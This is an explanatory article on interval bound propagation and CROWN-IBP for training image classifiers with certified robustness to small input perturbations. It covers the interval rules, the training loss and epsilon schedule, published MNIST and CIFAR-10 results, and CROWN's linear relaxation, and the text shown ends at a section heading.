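# Interval bound propagation and CROWN-IBP: training neural networks with certified robustness

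## What a robustness certificate is and how intervals compute one

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for training neural networks so that their resistance to small input changes can be proved afterwards. Researchers have developed it mainly on image classifiers. IBP starts with the range of values each pixel may take and carries those ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for every output. If the correct class has the highest output everywhere within those ranges, this proves that no permitted change to the image can alter the network's answer. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so a training program can repeat it at every step.

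The ranges tend to come out too wide, often too wide to prove anything if the network was not trained with intervals in mind. Much of the literature on IBP is therefore about how to make the ranges narrow. Researchers have used careful training schedules, tighter bounds early in training (CROWN-IBP), and better starting weights. This work is still of practical interest because, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the current leading methods of this kind all combine IBP with training on attacks.

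### Attacks, certificates and the error between them

Networks that classify images accurately often fail on images that have been changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. An image that an attacker has changed this way on purpose is called an adversarial example. Proving anything about adversarial examples requires defining which changes are allowed. Work on IBP almost always allows each input value to change independently by at most ε, the perturbation radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel may become up to 0.1 lighter or darker. The allowed images form a box around the original, called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε (the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest single entry). This is a narrow model of an attacker, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can put it far outside the box even though hardly anyone would notice the shift. Most papers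 use two radii, ε_train for training and ε_test for verifying the finished network, and the two may differ.

A classifier's raw outputs are scores, one per class, called logits, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. For an input x with true class y, the margin over another class i is

m_i(x) = z_y(x) − z_i(x),

where z_y and z_i are the two logits. The network classifies x correctly when all margins are positive. It is robust at x when all margins stay positive over the whole box, so everything turns on the smallest value that any margin takes there. A robustness certificate is a proof that this smallest value is above zero. Computing the value exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers therefore approach it from two sides, by searching for bad points and by bounding the margin from below.

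The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point in the box, steps repeatedly in the direction that raises the network's loss, and moves back to the edge whenever a step leaves the box. PGD can prove that the network is not robust in the box by finding a misclassified point, but it can also miss such points. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of a handwritten eight for which PGD, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts at ε = 0.1, found no misclassified point. An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a two.

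A certificate errs in the opposite direction because the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the input is safe against every attack in the box, including attacks not yet invented. If it is negative, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, describe their bound as a way to detect adversarial examples. It flags every one in a test set but may also flag some harmless images.

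Three error rates follow from this. Standard error is the share of unperturbed test examples that the network misclassifies. PGD error is the share that it misclassifies either on clean input or under a PGD attack, and since the attack may miss something, it is a lower bound on the true worst-case error. Verified error is the share of test examples for which the verifier fails to prove correctness over the whole box, and it is an upper bound on the same quantity. Gowal and colleagues measured all three on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, at ε_test = 0.1:

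| Training method | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65% | 27.72% | no useful bound |
| On PGD attacks, ε_train = 0.2 | 0.59% | 1.34% | no useful bound |
| Linear relaxation, ε_train = 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| IBP, ε_train = 0.2 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |

The true worst-case error of the IBP network lies between 2.11% and 2.23%, which leaves 12 images undecided. The network trained on attacks has the lowest PGD error in the table, 1.34%, and may well be the most robust of the four. But the solver found no non-trivial bound for it within the time allowed, so its worst-case error could be far higher.

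Verified error also depends on the verifier. The figures in the last column come from a slow solver. Gowal and colleagues stopped it after ten minutes per image, then fell back on a faster method, and counted an image as vulnerable if both failed. With interval bounds alone, the verified error of the same IBP network is 2.92%, because the solver could certify 69 images that the intervals could not.

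### Training on an upper bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. Written in terms of margins, the cross-entropy of one example is

L(x) = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_i(x))),

with the sum running over all classes other than the true one. It falls as any margin grows. Robust training replaces L(x) by the largest value of L anywhere in the box, and then minimises the average of these worst cases over the training data. The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the smallest margin, so some approximation has to stand in for it.

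Adversarial training approximates the worst-case loss from below. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out the standard method, which runs PGD on each training image and then updates the weights using the loss at the point PGD found. The resulting networks often withstand strong attacks. But the loss that training reduces is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can be small even when the worst-case loss is large.

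Certified training works from above. Suppose a verifier supplies, for each rival class i, a number m̲_i that the margin m_i does not fall below anywhere in the box. Because the cross-entropy decreases in every margin, each point x' in the box satisfies

L(x') ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(−m̲_i)).

The right-hand side does not depend on x', so it also bounds the maximum, and certified training minimises this expression. A low bound guarantees a low worst-case loss, but the weights that minimise the bound need not minimise the worst-case loss, because training on the bound also penalises any gap between the two. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, is therefore slightly too strong in stating that minimising the upper bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is minimised as well. In practice, most IBP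 training adds some of the ordinary loss and raises ε gradually from zero.

Gradient-based training needs a bound that is differentiable with respect to the weights. Interval bounds meet this requirement. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the interval operations used in neural networks are differentiable almost everywhere, whereas a verifier that calls an external linear-programming solver at each activation gives no such derivative. The bound must also be quick to compute, since training computes it for every image in every pass through the data.

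Interval arithmetic is much older than its use in deep learning. Programmers apply it to numerical code to compute ranges that are certain to contain the result. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced intervals into network training, along with several more precise ways of describing a set of values. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues used only intervals and reported better verified error than the more elaborate methods on most of their benchmarks.

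The slower alternatives fall into two groups. Exact solvers translate the network into a mixed-integer program or a logical formula, and in the worst case they check every combination of neurons being on or off. Linear relaxations, such as the one Wong and Kolter use, enclose each nonlinear unit between straight lines. They are faster than exact solvers, but Zhang and colleagues report that they can slow training by a factor of up to hundreds. Verifiers of a finished network can take more time, though their developers still compete on speed every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

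### The interval rules

A feed-forward network alternates two kinds of step, and IBP needs a rule for each. An affine step multiplies the current values by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b; fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine. An activation then applies a fixed function to each value separately, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

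For the affine step it is convenient to describe an interval by its centre μ and its radius r, half its width. At the input, μ is the original image and every entry of r equals ε. The rule is

μ' = Wμ + b, r' = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To see why, take a single output, a weighted sum of inputs. Its largest value comes from setting each input to the top of its range if the weight is positive and to the bottom if the weight is negative. Either way that input adds the absolute value of its weight times its radius. The smallest value comes from the opposite settings, which subtract the same amount.

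Activations are easier to handle using the end points, l = μ − r and u = μ + r. The ReLU, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent never decrease, so the output interval runs from the activation's value at l to its value at u. A ReLU leaves the input interval [0.2, 1.8] unchanged and maps [−1, 3] to [0, 3]. The neuron in the second case is called unstable because it may be on or off depending on where in the box the network's input lies. The program then converts the interval back to centre and radius, applies the next affine rule, and repeats these steps until it reaches the output.

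Each affine layer thus needs two matrix multiplications, one by W for the centres and one by |W| for the radii, while an ordinary forward pass needs only the first. Since these multiplications take up most of the computing time, computing the intervals takes about as long as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues timed the training of a small MNIST network on one graphics card. A pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps. The linear-relaxation method they compared took two minutes, even with random projections to speed it up.

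Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound on the margin between the true class and a rival by merging the subtraction of their logits into the final weight matrix before applying the interval rule. Bounding the logits separately and subtracting the rival's highest value from the true class's lowest can give a looser bound, because the two extremes may be impossible to reach together. Suppose a hidden neuron h ranges over [0, 1] and feeds the true class with weight 3 and the rival with weight 2. Separate bounds give a lower bound of 0 − 2 = −2 on the margin. Subtracting the weights first shows that the margin is 3h − 2h = h, which never falls below 0. In their experiments, merging the subtraction brought a small but consistent gain in verified accuracy.

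### Where the slack comes from

The same problem arises in every layer before the last, where no such merging is available. When a single layer receives a box, the rules give the exact range of each neuron. But neurons in one layer depend on the same inputs, so their values are related, and intervals don't preserve those relationships. The next rule treats the neurons as if they varied independently, which can make its intervals too wide. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give a minimal example. The expression x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic with x in [0, 1] returns [−1, 1] because it treats the two terms as independent. In a deep network, the excess width from one layer carries into the next, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that the over-approximation grows as it passes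 through the layers.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this can spoil a certificate. Let the input be centred at (1, 0) with ε = 0.4, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, m = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.5.

Both hidden neurons have centre 1 and radius 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so both range over [0.2, 1.8]. Neither can reach zero, so both ReLUs are on throughout the box and can be left out of the formula. The margin is then (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 = 2x₂ + 1.5. Since x₂ is at least −0.4, the true minimum is 0.7, and the network is robust at this input.

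IBP, by contrast, fails to certify the input. It takes the lowest value of the first neuron, 0.2, subtracts the highest value of the second, 1.8, and adds 1.5, which gives −0.1. No single input produces this value, because the first neuron would need x₁ = 0.6 and the second x₁ = 1.4. The two-class cross-entropy is about 0.20 at the clean input and about 0.40 at the worst point in the box, while the interval bound is about 0.74.

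Now write the same function with different weights:

z₁ = 1 + x₂, z₂ = 1 − x₂,

keeping the formula for m. Both neurons now range over [0.6, 1.4], both are still always on, and the margin is still 2x₂ + 1.5 everywhere in the box. The interval bound becomes 0.6 − 1.4 + 1.5 = 0.7, which is exactly the true minimum. The method is the same and so is the function on this box (the two versions do differ elsewhere, for instance at the input (0, 0.5)). Only the weights have changed.

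Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula. For a network of two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and the same ε applied to every input, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε and the radius that IBP computes is |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so it misses the cancellation between contributions of opposite sign that the true radius includes. The formula applies to the example because both ReLUs stay on, and it gives a true radius of 0.8 and an interval radius of 1.6. The two radii agree for every output exactly when, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. In the first version, x₁ reaches the margin along one path with weight +1 and another with weight −1, so it has no effect on the margin, yet it accounts for all of the extra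 0.8 in the interval radius.

Training can remove this kind of slack. If we lower both weights on x₁ in the first version by t and raise both biases by t, the margin on the box does not change, so the true worst-case loss is flat in this direction. The interval bound, however, rises from −0.1 to −0.1 + 0.8t. It becomes positive once t exceeds 0.125, and at t = 1 the network is the second version. Unlike the true loss, the interval loss therefore has a gradient that favours reducing the cancelling weights.

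The function to be learned does not by itself prevent a network from having tight interval bounds, although it is harder to determine whether a real network can achieve them without losing accuracy. Baader and colleagues give an example of two ReLU networks that agree at every input, but over a certain box, interval propagation gives the range [0, 1.5] for one and the exact range [0, 1] for the other. They also prove that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function within that tolerance and whose interval bounds are within the same tolerance of the function's true range on every box. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but does not establish how large it must be or whether gradient descent would find it.

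Interval bounds are fairly tight for some trained networks but looser for others. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained with IBP had a verified error of 8.21% with intervals alone and 8.05% with the slower solver. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the figures at ε = 2/255 were 55.88% and 49.98%. The true gap may be larger still, because the solver sometimes ran out of time. Mao and colleagues measured the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius directly and found that training with IBP raised it substantially, while training methods that use no interval bounds barely changed it.

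## The view that a careful schedule is enough

Training can remove slack from interval bounds, so a bound that is loose on an ordinary network may still be good enough to train on. Gowal and colleagues based their 2018 case for IBP on this idea. They did not invent the bound, which they point out is equivalent to the interval domain of Mirman and colleagues and to the simplest verifier in another 2018 paper, by Dvijotham and several of the same researchers. The results in those two papers had suggested that good verified accuracy needs more precise bounds that take more computation. Gowal and colleagues thought the problem was the training procedure. They wrote that IBP used without special care gives a difficult optimisation problem and unstable performance, but that with a suitable loss and schedule the weights change until the intervals fit closely. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable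 Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), states more generally that tighter relaxations "are not necessary to reach tight verified bounds".

The claim covers only networks trained with IBP. IBP may prove nothing about a network trained without it, but this doesn't matter to someone who wants one certified classifier and can choose its weights.

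The other half of the case is that IBP is fast. At the speeds measured on the small MNIST network, 100 passes through the training data take just under six minutes with IBP and three hours and twenty minutes with linear relaxation, so 34 IBP runs fit into the time of one linear-relaxation run. Gowal and colleagues used the time saved to train larger networks, use larger batches and search over more settings. Their smallest network had 8,300 hidden units, the medium one 47,000 and the largest 230,000, which they describe as far more than in any verified network published before. They could not get the linear-relaxation method to run on any network larger than the medium one.

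### The loss

For an image of class y, IBP supplies a lower and an upper bound on every logit. Gowal and colleagues combine these into a vector of worst-case logits, which holds the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. Often no single image in the box produces all these values at once, but no image in the box can do worse. The cross-entropy of this vector is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They call it L_spec, because the property to be proved is the "specification", and they call the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image L_fit. The training loss is a weighted average of the two,

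L = κ·L_fit + (1 − κ)·L_spec,

where κ lies between 0 and 1. It can also be written as

L = L_fit + (1 − κ)·(L_spec − L_fit).

The difference in the second bracket is never negative, because the clean image is in the box, and it is zero when ε = 0. The loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how far the intervals allow the loss to rise. Wide intervals raise this penalty whether or not a real attack exists, so training narrows them.

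Earlier work by Mirman and colleagues and by Dvijotham and colleagues applied a softplus penalty to each rival class separately, which in terms of the margin bound m̲_i is ln(1 + exp(−m̲_i)). Gowal and colleagues replaced it with the cross-entropy over all classes together, ln(1 + Σ exp(−m̲_i)), and report that this works better but do not explain why. The slopes of the two penalties may explain it. When the bounds are very negative, as they are early in training, the softplus has a slope of nearly one for every rival, so training raises all their bounds with nearly equal weight. The slopes of the cross-entropy add up to less than one across all rivals, and the rival with the lowest bound gets most of that total. Training then mainly raises the bound that is furthest from being certified, and the size of the gradient does not grow with the number of classes.

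The bound m̲_i comes from merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of the two logits. Let a_j and b_j be the weights that connect hidden neuron j to the true class and to the rival, and let r_j be the radius of that neuron's interval. If we bound the two logits separately and then subtract, the neuron adds (|a_j| + |b_j|)·r_j to the radius of the margin's interval. If we subtract the weights first, it adds |a_j − b_j|·r_j. Merging makes no difference when the weights have opposite signs, but when they have the same sign it reduces the neuron's contribution by twice the smaller absolute value, times r_j.

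The merged bounds fit into the same loss without further changes. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so the program can set the true class's worst-case logit to zero and each rival's to −m̲_i. Merging adds little computation because it involves only the last layer, which has one output per class. Further back in the network, a ReLU separates each linear layer from the next, so their weights cannot be multiplied together in this way unless every neuron's state is known.

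### The schedule

Training begins with a warm-up of ordinary training, in which ε = 0 and κ = 1. During the ramp-up that follows, ε rises linearly from 0 to ε_train over a fixed number of steps, while κ falls linearly from 1 to a final value κ_end of either 0 or 0.5. Both then stay fixed for the rest of the run. If κ_end is 0.5, the ordinary loss keeps half the weight to the end; if it is 0, the network finishes training on the interval loss alone.

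Because ε and κ change together, the robust part of the loss grows slowly at first. Early in the ramp-up, the excess L_spec − L_fit and its weight 1 − κ each grow roughly in proportion to ε, so their product, the penalty, grows roughly with the square of the elapsed time. For example, the two-neuron network used earlier to show how slack arises has an interval bound on the margin of 1.5 − 4ε. If ε_train = 0.4, κ_end = 0.5 and the weights stay fixed, the penalty adds less than 0.002 to an ordinary loss of 0.20 a tenth of the way through the ramp-up, and 0.27 at the end.

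The schedule has to be fixed along with many other settings. Gowal and colleagues used these for their two main datasets:

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate cut tenfold at steps | 15,000 and 25,000 | 60,000 and 90,000 |
| Total steps | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Images per step (batch size) | 100 | 1,600 |
| Passes through the training data | 100 | 3,200 |
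| Ordinary training first | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Ramp-up | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| ε_train | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 | 10% above ε_test |
| κ_end | 0 or 0.5, whichever did better | 0 or 0.5, whichever did better |
| Changes to training images | none | random shifts and flips, normalised colours |
| Hardware | one graphics card | 32 TPU cores |

The ramp-up takes up a sixth of the training steps on MNIST, or about 17 passes through the data, and half the steps on CIFAR-10, or 1,600 passes. In both cases ε reaches its final value before the first cut in the learning rate, so the box grows while the learning rate is still at its full value. Gowal and colleagues do not derive any of these numbers from a principle, so anyone with a new dataset would have to search for them again. The value of ε_train on CIFAR-10 is also not quite clear, since their appendix puts it 10% above the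 test radius while their results table lists the two as equal.

Gowal and colleagues deliberately trained networks at a larger radius than the one used for testing. On MNIST, a network trained with ε_train = 0.2 had the lowest verified error at ε_test = 0.1, and a single network trained with ε_train = 0.4 had the lowest at ε_test = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They say that training at a larger radius helps robustness generalise from training images to new ones. They chose the best ε_train using the same test-set errors they report, which makes the scores slightly optimistic, but they gave the same advantage to the competing methods they trained themselves.

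### The results in 2018

On MNIST the recipe improved considerably on everything published before it. At ε = 0.1 the lowest verified error in the literature had been 3.67%, and IBP brought it down to 2.23%. At ε = 0.3 it went from 19.32% to 8.05%. Gowal and colleagues also trained networks of their own with the linear-relaxation method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, an extension of Wong and Kolter's, and checked them with the same slow solver:

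| ε_test on MNIST | Method | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Linear relaxation | 3.22% | 6.93% | 7.27% |
| 0.2 | IBP | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% |
| 0.3 | Linear relaxation | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| 0.3 | IBP | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| 0.4 | IBP | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% |

The common solver matters because a network trained on one kind of bound is often easy to certify only with that bound. Checking every network with interval bounds would have favoured IBP.

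IBP also used a larger network than its competitor, but size does not explain the gap at ε = 0.3. The medium and small IBP networks had verified errors of 9.74% and 10.25%, both far below the competitor's 26.92%. IBP's standard error was also about an eighth of the competitor's, so it did not gain its certificates by giving up accuracy on clean images.

The evidence is weaker at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Wong and colleagues had already published a verified error of 46.11%, which IBP did not match even with its largest network, at 49.98%. The gap was wider for the medium network, with 54.78% for IBP against a published 46.59% for linear relaxation. For the small network, it was about the same as for the large one, with 56.43% against 52.75%. When Gowal and colleagues trained the competing method themselves, they got 49.96%, almost identical to the result for their own large network.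 They suggest that linear relaxation is more effective when the radius is small and therefore gives somewhat better feedback during training. Here the looser bound needed a larger network to stay close, so the claim that tighter relaxations are unnecessary rests mainly on the larger radii. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they reported 67.96% for IBP against 78.22% for linear relaxation, but other researchers later disputed the IBP figure.

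### How tight the bounds became

Gowal and colleagues first illustrated the tightening on a toy problem. They drew 13 random points in a square, labelled five of them positive, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons to separate the two groups at ε = 0.08. They then densely sampled the box around one of the positive points and plotted the network's actual outputs together with the rectangle that IBP computes. Before training, the rectangle was far larger than the true set of outputs. The plots at steps 200 and 800 show it fitting that set more and more tightly.

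For the image classifiers, they compared the verified error from interval bounds alone with the verified error from the slow solver. If the intervals were still loose, the solver's error should be much lower. The table also lists the PGD error. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Dataset and ε_test | PGD error | Verified error, solver | Verified error, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
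| MNIST, 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 4.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 15.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 32.46% | 37.60% | 39.35% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the solver certified only 16 more images out of 10,000 than the intervals did, even though it had up to ten minutes per image. This is the best evidence for the view that a network can learn to fit a crude bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, the solver certified 590 more. The gap is smallest for the networks with the largest ε_train on each dataset. One explanation is that slack adds more to the training loss when the box is larger, so the weights have to change more. But the networks in the table also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

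The close agreement on MNIST is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. At ε = 0.3, there are 193 images for which PGD found no attack and the solver found no proof. Some may have an attack that PGD missed. For others, the solver may have run out of time, in which case the intervals and the solver agree only because both failed. The intervals could therefore overstate the error rate by anything from 0.16 to 2.09 percentage points at this radius. The error rate also depends only on whether a bound on the margin is above zero, so two methods can certify the same images even if one gives much lower bounds.

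### Which parts of the recipe matter

To separate the effects of their changes, Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a radius they chose to be difficult for IBP. They ran each combination ten times, and the table gives the median verified error from interval bounds. They computed this error with the merged last layer in every case, so the differences come from training, not from how the error was measured.

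| Network | Softplus | Softplus, merged last layer | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, merged last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Changing the loss to cross-entropy lowers the error by 4.4 points on the small network and by about two on the others. Merging the last layer helps the small network considerably when it trains with softplus, but with cross-entropy the gain is only 0.7 points on the small network and less than 0.1 on the other two. On the large network, that gain is well within the variation between runs, since the middle half of the ten results with both changes ranges from 16.00% to 16.74%. Gowal and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that networks with more capacity can adapt to a looser bound by themselves. The figures fit that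 interpretation, since going from the small to the large network with both changes in place lowers the error by 8.6 points, more than the two changes together achieve at any size.

Every run in the table used the ε schedule, because no network trained without it. The best accuracy without the schedule was 11.35%, which is exactly what a network scores by predicting "one" for every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show a one. Such a network is certifiable but useless, because its outputs do not depend on the input and its intervals therefore have no width. If the intervals are enormous at the start, shrinking the weights until the image no longer affects the output is an easy way to reduce the interval loss, and the runs without the schedule probably ended this way.

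The ablation shows that IBP needs some schedule for ε, but not how good the schedule has to be. It includes no runs with a shorter or longer ramp-up, with κ held constant, or without the initial phase of ordinary training. For κ, Gowal and colleagues report only that starting at 1 and lowering it slowly gives more balanced networks with better accuracy on clean images. They describe IBP as stable because ten further runs of the large MNIST network gave similar results. But the network behind their reported 15.01% at ε = 0.4 did better than at least three quarters of the large networks in the ablation.

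### Why the schedule is needed

Gowal and colleagues give their own explanation of why the schedule matters in an appendix on first-layer filters, the small weight patterns that a convolutional network slides across the image. In networks trained with IBP, most of the filter entries were close to zero. They conclude that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, so larger networks are often preferable. But the intermediate intervals can explode in larger networks, which they give as the main reason ε needs careful scheduling.

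The explosion follows from the interval rule for linear layers, which multiplies the radii by the absolute values of the weights. If each of the large network's seven linear layers made the intervals five times wider, and the ReLUs did nothing to narrow them, the output radius would be about 78,000 times ε. At ε = 0.4 that is more than 31,000, and logits of ordinary size would make no visible difference to the loss. The MNIST schedule raises ε by only 0.00004 per step when ε_train = 0.4, so the output radius would be about 3 after the first step of the ramp-up. At that size the loss still depends on what the network predicts, and its gradient can reduce the widening factors before the box has grown much. The ramp-up works if these factors fall quickly enough as ε grows. A deeper network multiplies more of them together, so it needs a slower or more careful start.

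This problem comes from the looseness of the bound, even if little of that looseness remains at the end of training. In the same appendix, Gowal and colleagues suggest combining IBP with tighter but slower relaxations in the initial stages of training deeper and wider networks. This is compatible with the claim that a finished network does not need the tighter relaxations, because the suggestion concerns only the period before the weights have adapted. The following year, Zhang and colleagues, including Gowal and Stanforth, two of the earlier paper's three lead authors, introduced CROWN-IBP on the grounds that very loose bounds in the initial phase can make IBP training unstable.

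## The view that training should begin with tighter bounds: CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues accept that a network can learn to fit interval bounds, but they see a problem at the start of training. Whether IBP starts from random weights or from weights left by ordinary training, the intervals can be so wide that the robust loss hardly depends on what the network predicts. They report that training on interval bounds alone often diverges, and that IBP remains hard to tune even with the ε schedule and the added ordinary loss that Gowal and colleagues introduced.

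CROWN-IBP trains on a tighter bound during the ramp-up and gradually shifts to interval bounds. This keeps the robust loss in a reasonable range from the start and gives the network time to find weights that suit interval bounds. For the largest network on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, the researchers measured the average difference between the tighter margin bound and the interval bound over the training images. The difference was large at the start of the ramp-up and had almost disappeared by the end. This is consistent with their explanation, but two training runs can't show that the tighter bound was the reason training succeeded.

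The tighter bound comes from CROWN, a method for verifying trained networks that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN can search for the largest ε at which it can certify an image. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, it certified an average radius of 0.00997 against a randomly chosen rival class, compared with 0.00823 for Fast-Lin, an earlier method of similar speed. That is a 21% improvement, but the radius is only about a thirtieth of the ε = 0.3 common in work on IBP. Even with a tighter bound, certifying a network at that larger radius requires training it for certification.

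### Two lines around each ReLU

A linear relaxation bounds each neuron's output by linear functions of its input, so it keeps much of the relation between neurons that intervals lose.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. A ReLU that is always on or always off is already linear over this range, so only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s(z − l), with s = u/(u − l) and 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

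The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the tightest linear upper bound on this interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

CROWN chooses α to make the area between the lower line and the ReLU as small as possible. To the left of zero, the line lies below the ReLU's value of 0 and encloses a triangle of area αl²/2. To the right, the ReLU equals z and the triangle has area (1 − α)u²/2. The total,

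[αl² + (1 − α)u²]/2,

is linear in α, so its minimum is at one of the two extremes. This gives the adaptive rule: α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and α = 0 if it is smaller. Fast-Lin uses α = s instead, which makes the two lines parallel, and so does the method of Wong and Kolter, which later papers call the convex adversarial polytope.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues construct similar bounds for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, using tangent lines and lines through the end points. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, since it needs only one line above each activation and one below.

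### The backward pass

CROWN starts at the output and works back towards the input. Take the margin m_i, with the subtraction of the two logits already merged into the last layer's weights. It is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant:

m_i = Σ a_k ReLU(z_k) + c.

To bound m_i from below, CROWN replaces each ReLU by one of its two lines. If a_k is positive, a smaller ReLU value lowers the margin, so the lower line is the safe choice. If a_k is negative, a larger value lowers the margin, so CROWN uses the upper line. This gives

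m_i ≥ Σ a_k d_k z_k + c',

where d_k is α_k for a positive coefficient and s_k for a negative one. The new constant c' equals c minus the sum of a_k s_k l_k over the neurons with negative coefficients. Neurons that are always on have d_k = 1 and those that are always off have d_k = 0; neither changes the constant.

Each z_k is itself a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before. Substituting z = Wh + b turns the row of coefficients a_k d_k into a new row, which is the old one multiplied by W, and adds Σ a_k d_k b_k to the constant. CROWN then replaces the ReLUs in h in the same way and continues until only the input x remains:

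m_i ≥ g·x + c'',

with g holding one coefficient per input value and c'' collecting all the constants. The smallest value of this linear function over the box around an image x₀ is

g·x₀ − ε Σ |g_j| + c''.

Moving each input value by ε against the sign of its coefficient gives the minimum. For balls defined by another norm, the corresponding dual norm replaces the sum of absolute values, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

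IBP takes absolute values in every layer, while the backward pass takes them only once, when it reaches the input, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel before then.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of slack has z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.5, with the input centred at (1, 0). At ε = 0.4 both neurons are always on, so the backward pass subtracts the formula for z₂ from the formula for z₁ and x₁ cancels. The resulting lower bound on m is 0.7, which is the true minimum, whereas IBP gave −0.1.

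At ε = 0.6 both neurons range over [−0.2, 2.2] and are unstable. The upper line has slope 2.2/2.4 = 0.917 and intercept 0.183. Since 2.2 is larger than 0.2, the adaptive rule sets the slope of the lower line to 1. The first neuron has a positive coefficient and gets the lower line, and the second has a negative coefficient and gets the upper one:

m ≥ z₁ − (0.917z₂ + 0.183) + 1.5 = 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ + 1.317.

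At the centre of the box this function equals 1.4, and its coefficients add up to 2, so its minimum is 1.4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.2, slightly below the network's true minimum of 0.3. IBP combines the lowest output of the first neuron, 0, with the highest output of the second, 2.2, which gives a lower bound of −0.7. Only the backward pass therefore certifies this input.

The bound depends heavily on α. With α = 0, the first neuron drops out, so nothing cancels the second neuron's x₁ and the bound is −0.7, the same as IBP's. With the parallel line, α = 0.917, the bound is 0.217, slightly better than the adaptive rule's 0.2, even though the area between the parallel line and the ReLU is eleven times as large as for the adaptive rule's line. The adaptive rule minimises each neuron's error separately, which usually improves the final bound but does not always give the best one.

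CROWN's backward bound can also be looser than IBP's. If a neuron's input ranges over [−0.5, 1] and its output contributes to the margin with weight 1, IBP takes the lowest output as 0. CROWN's lower line with slope 1 falls to −0.5, which no ReLU can output. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certified fewer images than IBP on networks that had already adapted to interval bounds. Before that adaptation, the benefit of tracking cancellation between neurons usually far outweighs this effect.

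### Interval bounds for the inner layers

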